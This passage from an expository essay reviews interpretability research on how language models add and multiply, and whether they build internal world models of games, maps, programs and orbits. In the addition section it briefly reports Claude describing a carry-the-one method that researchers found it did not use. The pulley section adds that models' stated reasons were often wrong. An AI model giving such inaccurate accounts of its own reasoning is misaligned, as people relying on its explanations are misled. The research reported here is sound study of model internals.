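The better evidence comes from switching neurons off. When the researchers disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell more on questions to which the rule applied than on others. On average it fell by 29 per cent from a starting level of 95 per cent. It didn't fall further partly because other rules still favored the right answer. In a second test, they used the numbers in each question and its correct answer to work out which rules should apply, then disabled neurons for several of those rules at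 once. This reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply. In Pythia, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, even in versions saved early in training. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

The theory explains ordinary mistakes less well. A bag of heuristics could fail because too few rules apply to a question, or because the rules that apply don't activate properly or favor the right answer too weakly. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 questions that Llama 3 got right with 50 that it got wrong. The questions it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, which is evidence against the first explanation. The neurons' combined support for the correct answer was stronger on the questions it got right. This fits the second explanation, but the difference and the sample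 are both small.

### A rough total and an exact last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar division of labor in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company released in October 2024. They built a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers out of 30 million "features", units that are often easier to interpret than neurons, and traced how the features influence each other. They then checked the main connections by changing the features' activity in the original model.

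Researchers found that a model adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" leading to a feature for "the sum is about 92". The other handles only the last digits. Its feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to "the sum ends in 5", which is a lookup in a memorised table of one-digit sums. Together the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, which is not what the researchers found inside it.

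The approximate path doesn't have to be accurate for the combination to be exact. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 always selects the right one. Here the estimate is off by 3. If it had been 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, and the answer would have been wrong by ten.

A heuristic can be useful in texts that have almost nothing in common on the surface. The same last-digit feature was also active outside sums, in a table of astronomical observations and in a journal citation. In the table, earlier observations had lasted about 39 minutes and the next one started at minute 6, so it should end at minute 45. The citation was to volume 36 of *Polymer*, whose volumes count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed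 from 1995 to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. The model uses the two paths for 36 + 59, but it may use others too.

### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activations for a number a are close to a combination of a itself and the pairs

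cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair gives the position of a hand that goes round a dial once every T numbers. The dial with T = 10 shows the last digit, and the one with T = 2 shows whether the number is even. Together, the pairs and the part that grows steadily with a form a kind of helix.

Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. On the dial with T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 points to 216 degrees and 59 to 324. The total is 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180 degrees, which stands for 5. On the dial with T = 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so the angles are 129.6 and 212.4, and their total, 342, stands for 95. The T = 100 dial would be enough if the model could read it perfectly, but neighboring numbers are so close together on it that a little noise would make the model mistake one for another. The T = 10 dial still gives the last digit clearly.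 This is close to how Claude splits addition into finding a rough total and an exact last digit.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers patched in only the fitted helix for a number instead of its full activations. This raised the score of the correct answer by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the full activations. The helix therefore contains most of the information about a number that GPT-J needs for addition.

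How the models turn two helices into one is still unclear. An obvious candidate is the trigonometric identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate that calculation in the network. They also say rotation may be only one of several methods the models use. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama 3.1 than in the other two models.

Nikankin and colleagues accept that the wave-like features matter but regard them as part of a larger collection. The two accounts may be less opposed than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds when the result leaves remainder 2 after division by 5 also responds to one position on the dial with T = 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to the most important neurons in GPT-J rise and fall with the numbers in the question, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The same neurons could each be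 a heuristic and together form a rotation.

### Whether the combination is an algorithm

A set of partial rules that always gives the right answer seems to count as an algorithm. The table for 158 can be made into one. The last digit and the remainder after division by 3 together repeat only every 30 numbers, a case of the Chinese remainder theorem, so adding a rough estimate that is accurate enough always determines the answer. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes small networks as combining partial rules in this way to add on a clock face with n hours. They split the problem into a handful of smaller ones, and the answer is the number that fits all of them. The paper calls this an abstract algorithm because networks with different low-level circuits share the same overall plan.

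Reliability is a better reason than the order of the steps for not calling a bag of heuristics an algorithm. An algorithm can do several things in parallel, but it guarantees the right answer if every step works, whereas a bag of heuristics only makes the right answer likely. Llama 3 8B got 97 per cent of Nikankin and colleagues' additions right but only 84 per cent of the multiplications, and its individual neurons often fail to respond to questions that their own rules cover.

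The rules also cover a limited range, unlike column subtraction, which works for numbers of any length because it repeats the same step for each column. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 contributes nothing to a result of 40,000, which Llama 3 also has to write as more than one token. Models that split numbers into single digits need other methods, which might be closer to the column arithmetic taught at school.

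The answer may differ between models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that small models trained from scratch on addition, with each number as one token, can use several strategies, and that the representation they learn depends partly on chance and on the training procedure. It seems most reasonable to call exact parts combined by an exact rule an algorithm, and to say that the language models examined so far only approximate one. Neither the exact nor the approximate version is a simulation like the one in the five-ball example, because the partial results don't form a sequence of states. The result of either can still be used in a longer calculation. For (4 + 5) × 3, Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for 4 + 5 push Claude towards answering 9, but also feed a second set of features that use the 9 to reach 27.

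### Counting pulleys

Physical systems are a harder case for heuristics because the answer depends on how the parts connect. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) tested language models on pulleys, which psychologists have long used to study how people simulate machines in their heads. The models had to estimate mechanical advantage, the factor by which a system reduces the force needed to lift a weight. With a mechanical advantage of 4, lifting the weight takes a quarter of the force, but raising it by 25 centimetres means pulling a metre of rope. A simulation could find the factor by following the rope and comparing these distances. A simpler method is the heuristic of counting the pulleys, since systems with more pulleys usually have a higher mechanical advantage.

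The models received each diagram as drawing code, which gave the positions of ropes and pulleys as numbers. The first study used 810 diagrams with mechanical advantages from 1 to 5. Some contained extra pulleys that only redirect the rope, so the number of pulleys wasn't a perfect guide to the answer. Any diagram could also contain unconnected parts as a distraction. GPT-4o gave the exact answer 26.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice among the five values. Claude 3 Opus and two versions of GPT-4 were right 23 to 24 per cent of the time.

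Although inaccurate, GPT-4o's average estimates rose with the true mechanical advantage, which accounted for 42 per cent of their variation. The number of pulleys was the best predictor of every model's estimates, while rope thickness and ceiling height made no detectable difference. When the pulley count and other visible features were controlled for, the true mechanical advantage helped to predict only GPT-4o's estimates, and much less than the pulley count did. The models seem to have learned which features matter without working out what the system does.

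In the second study, the four models compared each of 30 working systems with a jumble of the same parts in random places, and chose which had the greater mechanical advantage. They were right 81 per cent of the time on average, with a mean F1 of 0.80. F1 penalises both wrong choices and missed ones, and guessing gives about 0.5. However, the models' explanations were often wrong. GPT-4 once gave more pulleys as its reason for choosing the working system, although both systems had three.

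In the third study, the parts of the non-working system were also neatly connected, but pulling the rope transmitted no force to the weight. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.71 on the jumbled systems to 0.46, a smaller drop than a comparison with the four-model average of 0.80 suggests. Claude 3 Opus fell further, from 0.90 to 0.38. GPT-4o chose the working system in 55 per cent of trials, slightly more than chance, but it didn't do consistently well on the same systems when the researchers swapped left and right, as it should have if it had understood some of them.

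Both models could tell a machine from a pile of parts but not a working machine from a broken one, even though the prompts invited them to think step by step in writing. Part of the difficulty may be reading a drawing from its code, since a model that misplaces the end of a rope will get the physics wrong even if it simulates correctly. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these scores do not measure what current systems can do.

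### Questions that expose a rule of thumb

Rules of thumb are enough for most ordinary questions because those questions resemble the ones the model learned the rules from. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache, nausea and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. Features for the pregnancy, the blood pressure and the other findings together activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and the model suggested asking about disturbed vision. Reaching this sensible suggestion doesn't require simulating the patient's circulation. Adding up the signs works well in textbook cases because the usual signs appear with the usual diagnosis.

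A rule fails when a change to the question breaks the connection between the cue and the answer, and making the question longer is often enough to do this. The last-swap rule for the five balls is always right after a single swap. If the swaps are random, and a place that no swap mentions keeps its ball, the rule is right about a given place 84 per cent of the time after two swaps, 52 per cent after four, and 22 per cent after ten, compared with 20 per cent for a blind guess. On a test with only one or two swaps, the rule would look like an imperfect simulation.

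Another kind of change affects the answer but not the cue. In the third pulley study, for example, both systems had the same number of pulleys, but only one worked. Adding a pulley that only redirects the rope changes the cue without affecting the answer. Robertson and Wolff cite two earlier examples. Lewis and Mitchell found in 2024 that language models' accuracy fell more sharply than people's when familiar reasoning puzzles took an unfamiliar form. In 2023, Wang and colleagues beat superhuman programs at the board game Go with simple tactics that would not defeat a human amateur.

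GSM-Plus and GSM-Symbolic are sets of school mathematics problems that have been systematically altered, for example by changing only the wording or the numbers. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026), tests with GSM-Plus showed that small changes such as a paraphrase or an added statement can lower accuracy substantially, and tests with GSM-Symbolic showed that accuracy varies between versions of the same problem with different details. A method that represented the quantities and worked through the problem should be much less sensitive to such changes.

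Naganna and colleagues examined neurons in Llama 3 to find out why rewording a problem affects the model's accuracy. They gave the 8-billion-parameter version the same 2,520 multiplications in three forms. It got 75.4 per cent right as plain symbols, 96.9 per cent as Python code and 65.3 per cent as word problems. The most important heuristic neurons overlapped across the three forms. When the model solved a problem in one form and failed in another, they copied the activations of these shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected 80 to 85 per cent of the failures in multiplication and more than 97 per cent of those in addition and subtraction, while copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

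They conclude that the model has one set of rules for all three forms, and that some wordings activate it less well. The neurons they copied sit in layers where the answer is already taking shape, so part of the improvement may come from copying the answer itself. If their explanation is right, though, a model that fails on a reworded question may still have the rules to answer it but not apply them.

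## Internal maps of a situation, and how complete they are

Every move in a board game changes the board, whereas the numbers in an arithmetic question stay the same while the model works on them. The legal moves depend on where the pieces now stand, so a list of moves is much like the list of swaps in the five-ball example. Researchers can train a network on such lists alone and then check whether it represents the board that the moves produce.

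### A board learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, to continue lists of moves. The lists gave only the square of each move, such as E3. They contained no colors, captures or rules, and nothing to show that the squares form a board.

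The main training set held 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time after training, compared with 93.29 per cent before. Remembering whole games can't explain this. When the researchers removed from the training set every game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

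They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20 per cent.

To find out whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues edited it. They adjusted the activations until the probe gave a different color for one square, and repeated the edit in later layers, which would otherwise partly restore the old board. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. On average, 0.12 moves were wrong or missing, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network can't have learned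 the legal moves for those boards from examples, so it must derive many of its predictions from the board it represents.

The need for a nonlinear probe left some doubt, because a flexible probe might compute part of the answer itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this doubt by changing the labels. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), so the label of an unflipped disc switches every turn. To convert this to black or white, a probe must combine it correctly with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe identified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 75 per cent for black, white and empty.

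The edit also became simpler:

x′ = x + αp

Here x is the vector of activations at one layer, p is the probe's direction for a label such as "mine" on square E4, and α sets the strength of the change. Making this change at every layer reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, which was slightly better than the earlier method's result.

### Chess pieces and a robot's position

The successful edits were all on the network trained on random games. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that the same techniques worked poorly on an Othello network trained on games between people. Karvonen suspected that the network's training set of about 130,000 games was too small. He trained transformers on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, written as ordinary text. The larger one, with 16 layers and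 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. A linear probe read the contents of each square with 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.7 per cent on an untrained network.

Karvonen then deleted a piece that the network was about to move from the network's internal representation of the board, without changing the text. Before the edit, only 40.5 per cent of the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece, because the network usually moved that piece. After the edit, the share rose to 92 per cent. The remaining errors may come partly from the edit, which also made the positions of other pieces less clear in the representation.

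The chess network also represents the players' skill. A probe could tell games by weak players from games by strong ones 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.3 per cent for an untrained network. After 20 random moves, the network won only 16.7 per cent of its games against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish. When Karvonen added a vector for high skill to the activations, the network won 43.2 per cent. One explanation he offers is that random moves look like weak play, so the network continues in that style. If so, in the terms of the essay *Simulators*, the network would be simulating the players as well as keeping track of the board.

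A computer program also moves through a series of states. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a transformer on programs for a robot in a grid, with instructions such as "move" and "turn left". Each training text gave five pairs of grids and a program that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, but never showed the grids in between. The model wrote a correct program for 92.4 per cent of new tasks. As it wrote each instruction, the researchers used probes to try to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. Accuracy across all three combined was 63.2 per cent for a linear probe and 82.3 per cent for the most flexible probe.

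These scores could be misleading if the activations contain only a record of the instructions and the probe has learned to run the program from that record. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions mean. In one version, "turn right" moved the robot forward and "move" turned it left. They ran the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to read the resulting states from the original activations. If the activations held only a record of the instructions, probes should learn to read the new states as easily as the original ones.

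When the probes were tested on meanings the model had never encountered, accuracy fell from 63.2 to 53.1 per cent for the linear probe and from 82.3 to 76.1 per cent for the most flexible one. The model therefore represents something about the robot's real states. But 76.1 per cent is still high, which shows how much a flexible probe can work out for itself. Jin and Rinard didn't edit the represented position, so their experiment doesn't show whether the model uses it to choose the next instruction.

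### Many local rules for one board

Finding an accurate internal board in a network doesn't show how the network computed it. Researchers who reverse-engineered Othello-GPT in 2024 found many independent rules, each for a small part of the board. For example, a rule could mark B4 as captured when a player has just played A4, B4 held an opponent's disc and C4 holds one of the player's own. A capture elsewhere would need another rule. The rules often push the represented state of a square in opposite directions during a forward pass. The researchers' best guess was that the network computes the board with a bag of heuristics, although they couldn't rule out that it also uses a single compact procedure.

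Later work suggests the same. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) use decision trees (branching series of simple questions) to find neurons that encode particular rules of the game.

Othello-GPT can't, in one forward pass, replay a game from its list of moves as a person would, starting with four discs and updating the board after each move with the same capture rule everywhere. A game can have 60 moves, and Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board move by move would take as many layers as moves, while Othello-GPT has eight. The network does represent which discs each move flips, which is the difference between one board and the next, but it can't apply 60 of these changes one after another.

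The network seems to combine predictions based on the board with shortcuts that bypass it. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues could often find all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one containing the complete board. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the network's internal board still changed its predicted moves late in the game, with only 0.11 errors on average.

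The local rules get nearly every square right, so their use doesn't show that the network's map of the board is poor. A reader of the 2024 analysis replied that a large set of such rules may be close to the best method available to a network of this shape. Tests of how a network computes its map don't measure how complete the map is, so completeness needs separate tests.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

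The usual behavioral test is whether a model's next step is legal. Vafa and colleagues show how weak this test is with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions without keeping any record of the board. The test is even weaker for the five balls, because any sequence of swaps is legal.

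Their alternative is to compare longer continuations, using two tests:

- **Compression** takes two different sequences that lead to the same state. The model should accept exactly the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction** takes two sequences that lead to different states. Some continuations are then legal after one sequence but not the other, and the model should tell which these are. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also treats differently. Precision is the share of the differences the model makes that are real.

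They applied these tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training text gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, east". One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the city. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

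| Result, in per cent | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Probe reads the intersection | 91 | 92 | 99 |
| Compression | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Distinction, precision | 35 | 37 | 99 |
| Distinction, recall | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Valid routes with 1% detours | 66 | 64 | 100 |
| Valid routes with 10% detours | 6 | 4 | 100 |

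The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places, and a probe could usually identify its current location from its internal state. But in 90 per cent of the compression tests, which compared two routes to the same intersection with the same destination, the model acted as if the streets open from there depended on the route taken.

Detours exposed this weakness. At each step, with the probability given in the table, the researchers replaced the model's turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of routes should contain at least one, since routes in the training data average a little under 40 turns. About a third of the routes failed, which suggests that the model hardly ever recovered from a single forced turn.

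The random-walk model did much better. Even when half of its turns were random detours, 97 per cent of its routes were valid. It was larger than the shortest-route model and had far more training data, 91 million sequences compared with 2.9 million. Size and data probably don't explain the whole difference, because the traffic model was as large as the random-walk model and had 31 million sequences, yet did no better than the shortest-route model. The variety of the random walks seems to have mattered too, since shortest routes contain few examples of how to continue after a wrong turn.

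Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each model's routes imply. Their method kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. To check whether random errors could explain this, they added such errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

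The compression test is very strict, though. For each pair of sequences, the researchers sampled 30 continuations after one, and the model scored zero if it gave any turn in any of them a probability of less than 1 per cent after the other. The random-walk model scored 50 per cent and still handled almost any detour, so a map can fail the test fairly often and remain useful.

The Othello-GPT network trained on random games passed, scoring 98 per cent on compression, and at least 96 per cent of its games were legal at every rate of random detours. The one trained on championship games scored zero on compression, and only 5 per cent of its games were legal when 10 per cent of moves were random detours. These results agree with the taxi results. They also mean a network can pass demanding behavioral tests even if it computes the board with local rules.

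### Good orbits and bad forces

Someone who understands a system should be able to apply that understanding to a new question after a few examples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in its inductive bias probe, which fine-tunes a model on a small new task and examines how the model generalises. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another. Despite its name, the probe doesn't read activations.

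In the five-ball example, the new task might assign each of the 120 possible orders a random label, 0 or 1. After fine-tuning on a hundred labelled lists of swaps, a model that bases its answers on the final order should give the same label to any two lists that produce the same order, even if neither was in the fine-tuning data. Across many random labellings, it shouldn't consistently give the same label to two lists that produce different orders. The results show which differences between lists affect the model's answers.

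The best-known experiment applies the idea to planets. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

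where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

For our own solar system, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 1 per cent of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for the formula that best matched the model's predictions. For one sample of systems, the program returned a formula in which force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which makes no physical sense. Four other samples gave four different formulas. The program recovered Newton's law every time when it used predictions from a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

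The strange formulas are probably not laws that the transformer uses, because a formula search will return some formula for any set of poor predictions. The experiment does show that the transformer had no simple, general representation of force that a little training could bring out. On Andreas's scale, the transformer is closer to an orrery than to a simulator with gravity.

The test may have been unfair, because a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a heavy sun, so representing that mass would do little to help a network predict positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion does reveal the masses. They also made the task easier by fine-tuning on two points from each orbit and asking about the rest of the same orbit, but the formula was again wrong.

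They also tested Othello. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, the same as an untrained network. For telling different boards apart, it scored 0.62, while the untrained network scored 0.84. Learning to predict moves had not led the transformer to rely on the board when learning new tasks. One reason seems to be that the networks group boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to write out the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

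This is compatible with the linear probe's 99.6 per cent accuracy on Othello-GPT, because a network can represent the board and still generalise from other features when it learns something new. The networks in the 2025 study also chose a legal move only about 90 per cent of the time, while the original Othello-GPT was almost perfect, so their internal boards may have been less accurate to begin with.

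### Reading a state, using it and computing it

Discussions of world models often merge three claims that each need different evidence: that researchers can read a state from a model's activations, that the model uses this state to produce its output, and that it computes the state by applying a transition rule.

| Experiment | Can the state be read? | Does the model use it? | Does a transition rule produce it? |
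|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT (Li and colleagues; Nanda and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, edits change the predicted moves | Evidence favors many local rules |
| Chess (Karvonen) | Yes | Yes, though edits have side effects | Not tested |
| Robot programs (Jin and Rinard) | Partly, after controlling for the probe | Not tested | Not tested |
| Taxi routes (Vafa and colleagues) | Yes, for the intersection | Not tested by editing; routes to the same state often get different continuations | Not tested |
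| Planets (Vafa and colleagues) | Not tested with a probe | Fine-tuning shows little sign of it | Not tested directly |

The taxi models show that an accurate probe doesn't prove that a model's internal map is complete. A linear probe found the right intersection more than 90 per cent of the time, yet the models failed the compression test. They would have passed if they had chosen turns from the intersection and destination alone, so their choices must also depend on how the taxi got there.

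Passing the compression test isn't evidence of a transition rule either, because a function that computes the final board from the whole list of moves at once would also pass. More direct evidence would come from changing an intermediate state inside the model, as in the example of the balls, and seeing the next state change accordingly.

### From small networks to large language models

Most of these experiments use small networks trained on a single kind of text. They show what a transformer can learn from predicting the next token, but a large language model is trained on text about millions of situations and may represent any one of them less fully. It may also have learned more general ways of representing situations.

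Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, and that matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples was up to 99 per cent accurate. The models also learned similar features to one another. The Othello result therefore extends to other architectures and larger models, but these models were still trained specifically on the game.

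In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues tested eight large models, without special training, on puzzles about which of three people sits in which seat. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. It scored only 21 per cent on compression, which tests whether a model treats two sets of clues alike when they leave the same arrangements possible. GPT-4 often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. The highest compression score was 53 per cent, from Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters.

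If anything, these scores are too high. A model failed a test if it was inconsistent about any one of five sampled statements, so checking more statements could have lowered the scores but not raised them. If the five were independent, a score of 21 per cent would mean that GPT-4 was inconsistent about roughly one statement in four. That is a lot for a puzzle with only six possible arrangements, especially as the models could reason in writing. All eight models are from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't measure current ones.

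*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) examines when large models use the states they represent. It gives models observations about an invented network of connected points, then a different task on the same network, such as one that amounts to moving two steps to the right. The instruction can't just use the word "right", because its meaning would change if the network were rotated or reflected. The study distinguishes building a representation of the network from using it to make predictions, and finds that a few worked examples in the prompt lead models to use the representation. A model that gets such a task wrong may therefore have the right map but not be using it.

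*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) likewise summarises the wider evidence as showing that language models can represent game states and geographical coordinates, but often fail when they have to track changes or reason through several causal steps. The paper tries to fix this by training models to predict several tokens at once. The taxi results suggest why this might help, since many of the differences between a good map and a bad one only appear several steps ahead. The random-walk model scored 100 per cent on compression when researchers compared only the next turn after two routes to the same state, but 50 per cent when they compared full continuations.

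### The dispute over world models

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has defended the optimistic view with the example of a detective novel. Suppose the last page reads "The murderer is" and the next word is the name. To predict the name reliably in new novels, a system has to work out the plot. More generally, text is a product of events in the world, and a network that gets better at predicting text has to learn more about what produced it.

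Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, makes a similar argument. In a 2023 television interview, he described giving GPT-4 a puzzle about a house with white, blue and yellow rooms. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wanted every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 advised him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone. Working this out means starting with the rooms' current colors, applying the rule about fading and predicting the later colors, but a single correct answer can't show whether GPT-4 did this.

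Jacob Andreas's case depends less on how chatbots behave. As Li and colleagues describe, he and others reported in 2021 that language models trained on short texts about changing situations encode at least part of the state of the things described. On his scale from tables to simulators, the question is also one of degree, so faults in a model's map don't show that it has no map.

Together with Othello-GPT and the chess network, this is good evidence that predicting text can produce internal states that a model uses. Sutskever's argument is a weaker guide to how complete those states will be. Training rewards whatever predicts the next token, and the shortest-route taxi model predicted turns almost perfectly with a faulty map. The errors had little effect on its predictions until it had to leave its usual routes.

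Melanie Mitchell and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field's claims, start with what a world model should let its user do. For Mitchell, people's world models are compact, abstract and causal, so people can use them in new situations. The best evidence for her side is the local rules in Othello-GPT and the changing force laws, because in both cases the model predicted well without a single general principle. Her opponents can reply that Othello-GPT's internal board kept working after detours and on impossible boards, which is already a good deal of generalisation.

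Marcus stresses reliability. Ordinary software keeps an explicit record of the things it deals with and updates it when they change, and he argues that language models have no such record. For example, chatbots can recite the rules of chess and still make illegal moves. This isn't a fixed limit of transformers, since Karvonen's network, which is very small, makes legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. But at that rate, a player who makes 40 moves has about an 8 per cent chance of making at least one illegal move, whereas a chess program that stores the board and checks each move against the rules makes none.

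## Following a sequence of changes within one pass

A person following the four swaps of the balls would work out CBADE, CABDE, EABDC and EADBC in turn. A model that answers immediately has to work out the final order from the list of swaps in a single forward pass. Othello-GPT has too few layers to replay a long game move by move, but there are other exact methods.

### Four ways to combine the swaps

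In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li and colleagues describe four algorithms that a transformer might use to track the order of three or five objects through a sequence of reorderings. Each step can be any reordering, not just a swap, and the model has to give the resulting order after every step.

The **sequential algorithm** simulates the events, with one layer for each new change. For the four swaps, the first layer combines "swap 1 and 3" with "swap 2 and 3" to get CABDE. The second layer applies the third swap to get EABDC, and the third layer applies the last swap to get EADBC.

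The **parallel algorithm** needs the same small number of layers for a list of any length. It works for three balls because every reordering of three balls is a rotation of a triangle, with or without a flip. The network can count each rotation as forwards or backwards, depending on whether an odd or even number of flips came before it, and then add up the rotations without working out any of the orders in between. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for five balls.

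The **associative algorithm**, also known as an associative scan, combines neighboring changes in pairs, then combines the pairs in pairs, and so on. To see how this works, write each reordering as a list of the places the balls come from. The first two swaps together are 31245, which means that place 1 receives the ball from place 3, place 2 the ball from place 1, and place 3 the ball from place 2. The last two swaps together are 52431. One layer can work out both lists at the same time, since neither depends on the other. The next layer combines them:

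31245 followed by 52431 = 51423, or EADBC

How the swaps are grouped doesn't change the result, as long as they stay in the same order. The list 52431 describes what the last two swaps do to any row of balls. It isn't a stage in this sequence, since these balls are never in the order EBDCA. Each further layer doubles the number of swaps covered, so seven layers are enough for 128.

The **parity-associative algorithm** first uses a heuristic to work out whether the whole list amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps. This takes only a few layers and rules out half of the 120 possible orders. The algorithm then uses an associative scan to find the right order among the remaining 60.

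### What trained models do

The four algorithms give the same answers but leave different traces inside a network. Li and colleagues looked for these traces by activation patching on their pairs of lists that differ only in the first item. After a chosen layer, they replaced one list's activations with the other's at every position from the start up to a chosen point. The answer changes only if those positions include the one where the network holds the effect of the first item at that layer.

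Suppose the list has eight swaps. In the sequential algorithm, the effect of the first swap moves one position per layer, so the researcher has to replace the first two positions after layer 1, the first three after layer 2 and the first four after layer 3. In the associative algorithm, those numbers are two, four and eight. Probes should show a similar difference, because a probe can recover the order after a given swap only once the network has computed it.

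| Algorithm | Stretch to replace when patching | What probes can read |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Grows by one position per layer | One more order per layer |
| Parallel | Any stretch works in early layers, none later | Every order after a few layers |
| Associative | Doubles with each layer | Twice as many orders with each layer |
| Parity-associative | Doubles, but restores only part of the answer once the network has computed the parity | Every parity after a few layers, then twice as many orders with each layer |

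The researchers trained models on lists of 100 reorderings, mostly starting from Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. Some of the trained models showed the associative pattern and others the parity-associative one, and patching and probing gave the same classification. The researchers found no sign of step-by-step simulation, even though the training had rewarded the right order after every item. They also found no sign of the fully parallel method, although it would have worked for three objects.

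Pythia-160M has only 12 layers, too few to run the sequential algorithm on long lists, but the models didn't use it on short lists either, where 12 layers would have been enough. Li and colleagues point out that each pattern is necessary for its algorithm but doesn't prove that the network uses it, and that the real mechanism is probably messier. The models' attention gives some further support. In the parity-associative models, a few early attention heads attended mainly to the odd reorderings, as expected if they count them. The associative models had no such heads, and their attention formed a rough tree, with each layer reaching further back than the one before.

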